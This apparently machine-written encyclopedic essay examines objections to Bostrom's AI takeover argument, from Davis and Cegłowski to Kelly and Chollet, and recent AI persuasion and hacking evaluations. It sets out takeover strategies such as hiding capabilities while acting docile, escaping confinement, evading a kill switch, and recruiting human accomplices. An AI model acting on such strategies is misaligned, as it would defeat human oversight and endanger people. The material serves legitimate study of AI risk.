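# The "intelligence is not magic" objection to Bostrom's AI takeover scenario

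## Bostrom's step from intelligence to power, and the first objection to it, 2014–2015

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people could use that advantage to take control of the world. "Intelligence is not magic" is a short name for one group of replies. These critics often grant that very clever machines are possible, but they doubt that such machines could turn intelligence into power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the objection in October 2014. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, the AI researcher François Chollet and the psychologist Steven Pinker later made their own versions.

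Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In this debate, a takeover means an AI gaining control of the world against human wishes. Bostrom argues in the sixth chapter of his book that a superintelligence could achieve a takeover, and most of the dispute goes back to that chapter.

### The argument of chapter 6

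The chapter begins by comparing humans with other animals. Humans are neither the strongest species nor the best armed, yet, as Bostrom writes elsewhere in the book, the fate of gorillas now depends mostly on humans. He attributes this to a fairly small difference in mental abilities. Slightly better brains let humans pass on culture more efficiently, and the knowledge they accumulated over generations eventually led to spaceflight, factory farms and hydrogen bombs. He cites an estimate that humans now appropriate 24% of the net primary production of the planet's ecosystems, which is roughly the new plant growth on which everything else lives. He reasons that if a small advantage had such large effects, anything with a much larger advantage over humans could plausibly become extremely powerful.

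Readers soon questioned this premise. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, summarized the chapter in *Superintelligence 8* (2014). In the discussion below her summary, one commenter asked why general intelligence should be credited with human power. If cultural transmission made humans powerful, perhaps better ways of storing and sharing information make a species powerful. Another participant added that humans of 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as ours, but their capabilities were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Someone else replied that those early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

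The point about culture weakens the idea of a single isolated AI gaining power through intelligence alone. It damages Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because copies of a program can easily share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool everything any one of them learned in the past hour.

Bostrom lists strategically useful skills instead of putting a number on the machine's intelligence, and he calls an extreme degree of any of these skills a "superpower." He writes that even if someone could show that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, and it might turn out to be a bundle of tricks for passing IQ tests.

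| Superpower | The skill | What it could give an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | The means to raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, reached against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion, rhetoric | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
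| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Stolen computing power and money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies such as biotechnology | Weapons, surveillance, space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that earns money | Wealth to spend on hardware, services and influence |

Bostrom defines the superpowers strictly: an AI has the hacking superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than everyone else in the world put together. As he points out, at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. It also follows from the definition, without further evidence, that an AI with all six superpowers would be very hard to stop, because it would be ahead of everybody who might try. A critic therefore gains little by disputing what such a machine could do. The contested question is whether better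 thinking can produce abilities of that size at all, in a world where the other side has billions of people, working institutions and a long head start.

Bostrom answers that an AI need not start with every superpower, because it could use one to acquire others. An early system might be strong in mathematics and programming but hopeless with people, yet if it is good enough at improving minds, it can give itself the social skills it lacks. A system that excels at strategy might instead arrange for human researchers to improve it. He allows that some systems could have only one superpower, such as engineering, though he suspects that even engineering at that level may need a wide range of other faculties.

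He then sketches a takeover in four phases. In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build a seed AI, a first AI able to improve its own design, but human programmers still do most of the work. *Recursive self-improvement* begins when the AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers. Bostrom expects this to lead to an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI ability that occurs because each improved system is better at making the next improvement. In his account, the AI has all six superpowers by the end of the explosion.

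How fast that would go depends on a ratio he introduced two chapters earlier:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance, then d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. While outside engineers supply the effort, *O* need not depend on *I*. Once the system supplies most of it, *O* rises with *I*, for example as *O* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant. With *R* fixed, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of (*R*/*c*) ln 2. But if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate. If *R* rises faster than *I*, growth slows.

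So the intelligence explosion depends on how high recalcitrance is around the human level and above it. Bostrom admits this is hard to predict for improvements to algorithms. He thinks adding hardware and absorbing a library's worth of human writing might bring large gains even if the algorithms prove hard to improve.

*Covert preparation* comes next. The AI makes a plan, hides how capable it has become, and acts docile to avoid alarming its makers. If they have kept it on an isolated computer, it talks or hacks its way out. It acquires money and computing power, and it acts in the physical world through robots, automated laboratories, or people it has paid or persuaded. By the end of this phase it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. In the *overt implementation* phase, secrecy no longer matters. The AI might attack humanity directly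 with weapons it has designed and quietly spread, or it might destroy the human habitat by covering the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing centres.

One example in the chapter comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, and finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom warns against fixating on such details, since a superintelligence could probably devise a better plan than any human can. The general lesson he draws, which the critics reject, is that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

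Bostrom explains why he expects an AI to seek power in the next chapter. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Even that machine would have instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on, because these help with many other goals. Pinker and others later disputed this part of the case. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, shows the takeover conclusion depending on both this premise about motives and the premise that a superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources under its control. Davis's objection to chapter 6 is to the second premise.

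### Davis's review

Davis reviewed Bostrom's book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015. He called the book's opening chapters, on the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, the best survey of that material he had seen, and he agreed that a general AI would be potentially dangerous. Much of the review concerns whether giving a machine ethics is as hard as Bostrom believes, but Davis also accuses Bostrom of making three assumptions about intelligence itself.

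Davis first objects to Bostrom's equations for the growth of intelligence. He argues that they have to treat intelligence as one measurable quantity, bounded only by the limits of the universe. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thinks that defense fails because the forecast of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence depends on this assumption. Processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and they do not seem to explain much of the differences in intelligence between people.

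Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's observation that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a man. Davis accepts this but denies that the size of each gap shows how long it takes to cross. Because Einstein's special abilities are rare, scientists know less about them than about the abilities everyone shares, so the smaller gap might be harder for engineers to close.

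He is equally unimpressed by speed, writing that "all that running faster does is to save you time." If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can do, given ten times as long.

Bostrom's premise is that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis replies that evolution had already produced a much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power. If Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a man to a man and a mouse, Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but little control over what mice do.

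Finally, Davis says that Bostrom treats enough intelligence as virtual omnipotence. In the book, a superintelligence quickly acquires technical and psychological skills beyond any that existed before, and easily outwits eight billion people who do not want to be enslaved. Davis finds the same assumption in the hopeful passages, where a friendly superintelligence eliminates war and nearly all the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics.

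Davis's own view of the danger was more mundane. He proposed keeping power grids and nuclear weapons under conventional programs whose behaviour people understand well, and building into any robot a hidden device that cuts the power on a signal and that the robot cannot reach. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, replied that the AI would cooperate until it had found the switch or built a second AI without one. This reply works if the AI is already a master strategist and manipulator, but Davis was questioning whether intelligence would make it one. He also accepted that something can always go wrong, so he had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

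### Bensinger's reply for MIRI

Rob Bensinger answered Davis's review in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions he had seen, but said it attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes.

He is right about omnipotence. Bostrom never says that intelligence can be infinite or that it makes its owner all-powerful, and his argument needs neither claim. Humans cannot do everything, yet they hold a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. Bensinger writes that an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the same advantage over humans.

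The objection to a single scale of intelligence is harder to answer. Bostrom does say his equations are illustrative, and he suggests in a note that a mind's abilities could be represented as a surface in many dimensions. Davis had anticipated that defence, so Bensinger restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using a version from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose that people can build systems that are better at programming than they are, that those systems can build still better programmers, and that programming ability tends to bring various specific reasoning abilities with it. Then those reasoning abilities will explode too, unless something prevents it.

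This answers the charge that the argument collapses without a single number. A vague quantity can still support a useful forecast. Bensinger gives the example of a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago who guesses that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. The merchant could not define that quantity, and knowledge in fact grew through several quite different breakthroughs, but his guess would still have identified a real trend.

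The restatement makes clear that the argument depends on programming ability bringing other abilities along with it, which could be false for some of the abilities that matter. Bensinger himself notes that computers were already superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic while remaining subhuman at much else. He leaves several questions open: whether the first superintelligent AI will come from self-improvement, how much of that improvement will feed on itself, whether the gains will cascade or keep stalling, whether they will carry over into skills such as strategy and persuasion, and how fast all this would happen. Davis could accept all of these as a fair statement of his doubts. The forum post's author, who mostly sides with Bostrom, concedes that chapter 4 would have been stronger with models in several dimensions, but still expects a fast takeoff unless all the relevant abilities run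 into obstacles.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a favourable review of the book, collects objections to the same step from several other sceptics of the time. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good mental modules. On this view "there's no one place to improve it", so he did not expect any single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected, though only as an informed guess, that AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. In Bostrom's ratio, recalcitrance would then rise faster than intelligence and the explosion would die out. Grace, whom Brundage also cites, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it progress faster, which is a problem for a model in which effort drives growth.

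Davis claims that Bostrom assumes every gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. Bensinger, responding for MIRI, says that Bostrom does not claim the two always rise together. He adds that the link is trivial if "intelligence" means the kind of power that does not depend on an agent's muscles or particular surroundings. Anyone may define the word that way, but this does not resolve Davis's doubt, because it is then an open question whether faster and better calculation adds up to intelligence in that sense.

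The elephant example is weaker. Bostrom had already written that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and he credited human achievements to the architecture of the human brain. A comparison of brain sizes therefore leaves out what he calls quality of intelligence. Bensinger adds that the advantages open to machines, such as enormous speed, have little in common with the differences between mammal brains and would be hard for evolution to produce, so their absence from nature is little evidence about whether engineers could build them. That seems correct, but if the animal kingdom is a poor guide to the gap between people and machines, it is also a poor guide for Bostrom, whose argument opens with it. The human dominance premise then shows only that a change in mental abilities led to mastery of the planet at least once, over a very long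 time and with a great deal of help from accumulated culture.

Bensinger has the stronger argument on speed. Bostrom considers it physically possible for an AI to think at least a million times faster than a human brain. Nerves carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while light travels at 300,000,000. Neurons peak at about 200 firings a second, while an ordinary processor runs at some two billion cycles a second. An AI that thought like a human scientist but a million times faster would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

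Davis is right that a slower mind could match all this eventually, but a takeover is a contest, so catching up eventually would be too late. The forum post *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* illustrates this with a potion that lets a company's employees work ten times faster. According to the post, such a company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or the company sold it to a rival. Those exceptions matter as much as the speedup, because Bostrom's superpowers are relative to everyone else combined. A millionfold speedup gives a large advantage to the only party that has it, but a much smaller one if twenty parties have it.

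The calculation measures thinking time, however, and Bensinger draws conclusions from it about progress. He writes that advances which would have taken people tens of thousands of years could arrive "by Tuesday", and he compares the AI to a person who travels a thousand years into the past and could conceivably come to dominate that age. But his traveller can bring whatever modern technology he wants, whereas a fast-thinking AI starts with today's equipment and has to get anything else it needs built.

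Bensinger concedes much of this in a note. If a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, he writes, the resources to build it may limit the AI more than its thinking speed does, and people could more easily monitor and regulate the AI. Bostrom makes a similar point in an endnote about access to experimental apparatus. For example, if a ten-year project consists of nine years of thought and one year of construction, a millionfold speedup in thinking cuts the nine years to under five minutes but leaves the year of construction unchanged, so the whole project goes about ten times faster. That is still a formidable lead over a rival, but far less than gaining tens of thousands of years within days. Kelly and Chollet took up the question of how much real research consists of waiting on the physical world in 2017.

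Bensinger ultimately argues that large unexpected obstacles may exist but that nobody should count on them. This is sensible advice about risk, and a more modest claim than Bostrom's forecast. Davis was not persuaded. In August 2019 he discussed the relationship between greater intelligence and greater power again in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). The interviewer, Long (2019), described him in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* as sceptical that the risks from superintelligent AI were substantial and tractable enough to merit dedicated work.

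Neither man examined the six superpowers individually, and fast thought would not help equally with all of them. Improving software and hacking into it happen largely inside computers, where a fast-thinking AI can test its ideas about as fast as it has them. Social manipulation depends on people reading a message, believing it and acting on it, which they do at their own pace and for their own reasons.

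## Cegłowski's 2016 talk: can a cleverer mind make others obey?

Of the six superpowers on Bostrom's list, Maciej Cegłowski most directly attacked social manipulation in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk he gave at the Web Camp Zagreb conference on 29 October 2016. Cegłowski largely accepted that minds arise from ordinary physics and that minds far cleverer than human ones are possible. He spends half of the talk arguing that such a mind would still struggle to get its way. In the other half, he sets those arguments aside and considers what kind of belief the takeover scenario is and how it affects the people who hold it.

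MIRI published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, on 13 January 2017. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* lists it as Matthew Graves's first piece as a staff writer, though a later copy of the page gives the author's name as Matthew Gray. Graves praised Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's full argument and corrected him on one detail. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement is a useful step towards many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself.

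### Two cats

Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was alive in 2016 and almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to coax it, but if the cat did not want to go in, he could not make it, even if he gave up physics and devoted his career to cats. Cegłowski expects the complaint that this example exploits Hawking's disability, and answers that a new AI would have no body either. It would sit on a server and have to talk people into giving it what it wanted. A very large gap in intelligence might even make this harder, because a machine far more intelligent than people might be no better at thinking like a person than people are at thinking like a cat.

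Cegłowski first imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier, then replaces him with Einstein, who was not disabled and, according to Cegłowski, was burly. Einstein would have to use his muscles rather than his intelligence, and the cat could still resist him fairly well. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a robot body might struggle to make people do what it wants.

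Graves, writing for MIRI, responds to the first example that in a modern economy "an internet connection is enough." A program can trade shares, open an email account, rent computers, copy its own code onto them, and hire freelancers or permanent staff. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay somebody to put it there. In response to the second example, he argues that people, unlike cats, cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so it is easier to persuade, hire or blackmail a person through a text channel than to persuade a cat. He also doubts that force is separate from intelligence, since designing a rifle and aiming it are both cognitive tasks.

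This argument mostly works. Graves leaves out another difference, which is that Hawking has only one cat to persuade, while an AI on the internet could approach a million people and ignore everyone who refused. Bostrom thinks one easily persuaded accomplice would probably be enough.

But hiring people gives an AI less power than Graves suggests. A freelancer takes a cat to the vet because the payment clears, the errand is legal and the employer seems ordinary. Banks and websites can close an account once they learn who is behind it, and workers can quit. An AI that relies on hired people therefore has to stay hidden, or make each task look innocent, until it no longer needs them. Bostrom's scenario allows for this by including a phase of covert preparation, but the takeover then depends a good deal on how long the AI can keep its secret.

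### The emus

In Cegłowski's next example, the cleverer side is a whole society. In the 1930s, he says, Australia sent troops with machine guns mounted on fast pickup trucks to massacre the emus that were troubling its farmers. The emus won by avoiding pitched battles and disappearing into the landscape.

The real operation was much smaller. In November 1932 Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery went to the Campion district of Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus had arrived, with two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. Meredith did once mount a gun on a truck, but the truck could not gain on the birds and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. In the first six days his men fired 2,500 rounds and killed between 50 and 500 emus, depending on the account. The government withdrew them, sent them back within a week, and recalled Meredith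 on 10 December, when his men were killing about 100 birds a week. He claimed 986 confirmed kills at exactly ten rounds each, which at least one historian considers very inflated. The story that the emus used guerrilla tactics seems to come from a joke by the ornithologist Dominic Serventy, who wrote that the "Emu command" had evidently ordered them.

Three men failed to shoot most of 20,000 birds. Farmers asked for the army again in 1934, 1943 and 1948. The government refused each time but continued the bounty scheme it had begun in 1923. People claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, more than ten times the army's monthly rate of confirmed kills. Fences also became a popular way to keep emus off farmland.

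Graves does not discuss this history, but in MIRI's reply he argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. The emu story fits his rule, since the government gave up a method that worked badly and kept one that worked well. But the successful method was paying a lot of people to shoot birds, which took money and organization more than brilliance.

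An AI attempting a takeover also probably would not get repeated encounters. The emus could not find out why the soldiers had left or what the government was planning next, but people who survived a failed takeover would know a good deal about what had happened and would have strong reason to start switching machines off. The AI in Bostrom's scenario hides until it has a decisive strategic advantage because it cannot count on a second try, so Graves's rule supports the scenario less than it first appears to.

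The fences are a problem for Cegłowski, though. People who wanted the land for wheat put up a barrier without getting a single emu to obey. Bostrom's gorillas are in the same position, since few humans could make one do anything in particular. An AI needs some people to cooperate while it is weak, but if it became as powerful as Bostrom imagines, it would not need anyone to obey it.

### Growing up

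Cegłowski's argument from childhood is that an AI would have to learn to understand people slowly, by interacting with them. Intelligent creatures begin life helpless and spend years among others before they can do much, and he says that among animals this developmental period grows with intelligence. An AI might develop faster, but events in the real world take seconds or longer to observe, and the first AI would have only humans to interact with. He concludes that it would have to grow up at human speed, and that people would have to care for it for decades before it was "coordinated enough to enslave us all."

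Graves replies for MIRI that a machine can absorb many people's experience at once. He imagines an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years. That makes 100,000 visits, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. In a year, the service handles about 2,430 such careers' worth of visits, so a system trained on one year of its data would have the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of medical experience.

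His arithmetic is right, and AI did later develop more in the way he suggests than in the way Cegłowski expected. Language models learned in months, without a childhood, from text that people had already written. But fifty thousand years of experience gathered in parallel is different from fifty thousand years in sequence. One year of data cannot show what a new drug does to a patient after ten years, and the records cover only treatments that doctors chose to give. These limits matter less for learning to persuade, because a conversation takes minutes and a model can hold a great many at once.

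Several of Cegłowski's other arguments deal more with self-improvement (brain surgery), civilization (the castaways of *Gilligan's Island*) and motives (complex motivations and a lazy roommate) than with control over others.

### The case from outside

In the second half of his talk, Cegłowski turns to the believers. He imagines people in robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of talk, their case seems irrefutable. Taking what he calls the inside view means judging that case on its merits. Taking the outside view means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and concluding that this is a cult.

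Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence resembles a religion. The AI has the attributes of God, and the believers say that everyone must act immediately and that they need money. He counts four ways the belief offers immortality, from medical nanotechnology to restoring people from the backups of a simulated universe.

Cegłowski also thinks belief in an AI takeover is harmful. Believers can argue that with trillions of future minds at stake, even a tiny chance of saving them matters more than fighting malaria or poverty. He remembers everyday hardship being excused the same way under communism, with a promise to fix the world first. He accuses some believers in Silicon Valley of "AI cosplay", meaning they behave like the machine they fear and seem to use Bostrom's list of superpowers as a checklist. Meanwhile, he says, the industry has built a powerful system of surveillance and social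 control and left it to people distracted by a crazy idea.

Graves's main answer, in MIRI's reply, is that psychology cannot settle a question about technology. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Medicine and religion are both said to heal the sick, and only the arguments and results can distinguish them. Rejecting all extraordinary claims means rejecting the true ones too. Graves finds that acceptable where experiments are easy to run, because the mistake will soon be discovered, but considers it a fatal flaw where they are not.

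Graves is right about this, and he concedes that looking crankish is some evidence against an idea, at least until one has heard the arguments. But he says less about the harm that believing the idea can do. People can be right about a danger and still behave badly because of it, so Cegłowski's complaint about megalomania in the industry could be fair even if Bostrom is right about everything. Graves says only that he is not sure people interested in AI alignment are worse in this respect than other programmers. He adds that nobody would set the nuclear security budget according to the temperament of Leó Szilárd, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb.

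The two halves of the talk are also in tension. Cegłowski calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and recalls driving home through the Vermont woods, listening to late-night radio, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He warns the audience that believers in superintelligence are often clever enough to out-argue anyone. If clever people can do that with words alone, then Hawking's cat is a poor guide to how much a cleverer machine could influence people.

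Cegłowski also complained that nobody could test these ideas. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", and Graves agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was a huge problem. Researchers can now test at least how well AI systems persuade and hack.

### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, or at the University of Oxford. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated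 it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

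The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

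This result doesn't quite match either side's expectations. Cegłowski doubted that a machine could understand people well enough to steer them, but these machines won without any obvious skill at reading people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 models and 76,977 people, had already found that training and prompting a model to persuade helped more than making it bigger. Model size is only a rough measure of intelligence, but the finding gives little support to the idea that persuasive power simply rises with intelligence. Davis's remark that running faster only saves time also fits the evidence poorly. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages.

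It is harder to get people to act. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 contest, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 6.6%. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

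These results are a long way from making people act against their interests on a large scale. The researchers asked only for a signature or a donation out of a bonus of at most £4, and they paid people to sit through the conversations. An actual campaign would have to reach people and hold their attention without paying them. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the debater and canvasser experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

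Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle whether a cleverer mind can make others obey, because it would inflict real harm on volunteers. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind came as close as they could in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their model changed participants' beliefs and behaviour on questions of health, finance and public policy, but they designed the study to avoid real harm.

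However, these figures are all averages. Turning a whole country against its own interests would take a large, lasting average effect, but an AI looking for an accomplice needs only one unusual person, perhaps for an afternoon, and can offer money as well as arguments. An average over paid volunteers is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about whether an AI could recruit an accomplice.

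### Evaluations of hacking

Cegłowski's cat examples don't apply to hacking, which requires nobody's consent. He complained that "we can't even build a secure webcam." He meant this as a reason to doubt that anyone could build a safe superintelligence, but insecure software would also make it easier for an unsafe one to break into computers.

The most recent official test is in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated computer network so far. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way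 in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do as well.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded that trend.

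Bostrom's forecast about hacking looks much better now than it did in 2016. But an AI would need to do much more than beat a simulated network to have the hacking superpower, because some real-world defenders have strong AI of their own. Graves pointed out in 2017 that people were already developing AI to find holes in programs so that someone could fix them, and that the implications for criminal hackers were obvious.

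## Kelly and Chollet on experiments, surroundings and self-improvement, 2017

Bostrom's list of superpowers includes both hacking and technology research. An AI that attacks a computer network learns within seconds whether the attack has worked, but experiments in much of science take longer to produce results. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this delay part of his case against a takeover in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), which the magazine published on 25 April 2017. Later that year François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, argued that similar obstacles would stop an AI from rapidly improving itself.

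Kelly's essay also appears on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He makes five claims:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. (Davis had made a similar objection.)
2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thought in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
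5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

A blog post, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, answers the second and fourth claims well. Kelly reasons that no design can be best at everything, and he asks why humans might not already be near the maximum. The post accepts that all minds involve trade-offs, but points out that human brains make them for a head that fits through the birth canal, low energy use and success in a social group, all of which a machine can give up. A machine also doesn't need infinite intelligence to be dangerous, only enough to beat human defences. The post concedes that the slowness of the physical world could be the main limit on a young AI, but then sets the fifth claim aside.

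### Thinkism

Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." He coined the term in 2008, in The Technium's *Thinkism*, to attack a scenario much like the protein-folding plan, carried out within a few days, that Bostrom later took from Yudkowsky. Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

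Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, which give contradictory results and lead to more experiments. In biology these take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. In physics they can require enormous machines, and he argues that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, so researchers still have to test them against reality in real time.

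Kelly expects AI to accelerate science significantly, partly because it will ask questions no human would. He calls the superhuman scenario "highly unlikely" but not impossible. He says that, like an asteroid strike, it is worth some preparation but shouldn't determine policy on everything else.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the 2008 essay, questions how much new data a discovery needs. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon and apparently never thought of making one. People had lenses for well over two thousand years before they built microscopes. A cleverer mind might find much that humans have missed in their existing data.

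Work on protein folding later supported both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

*Think Twice* also suggests four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more information from each, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. It proposes that a mind might learn as much from ten well-chosen experiments as a lesser mind would from a thousand, though real tests would still be necessary.

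Running experiments in parallel saves less time than it seems to. A laboratory can test a thousand one-year treatments at once, but it still has to wait a year for the results, and longer if they determine what to test next. Choosing better experiments can reduce the number of rounds, so it may be the most valuable of the four for an AI that needs results quickly.

### How much faster could science go?

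Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much is gained by adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, problems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. He expects a clever AI to work around some of these over time, such as by inventing better laboratory methods.

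He estimates that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of broad discoveries drive much of that progress, and that more talent would produce them faster. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for example, for about 25 years before they realized they could use it to edit genes. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, but comparing it with Bostrom suggests that thinking might become a million times faster while biology became about ten times faster.

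Kelly's objection about experiments hardly applies to mathematics, because proofs can be checked without a laboratory. A person or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Drug development looks more like Kelly's picture. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months, by early 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), by Xu, Ren and colleagues, reports an early trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. It was published more than four years after the design work, and larger trials still had to follow. Even if the AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, these results would have arrived only about a year and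 a half sooner.

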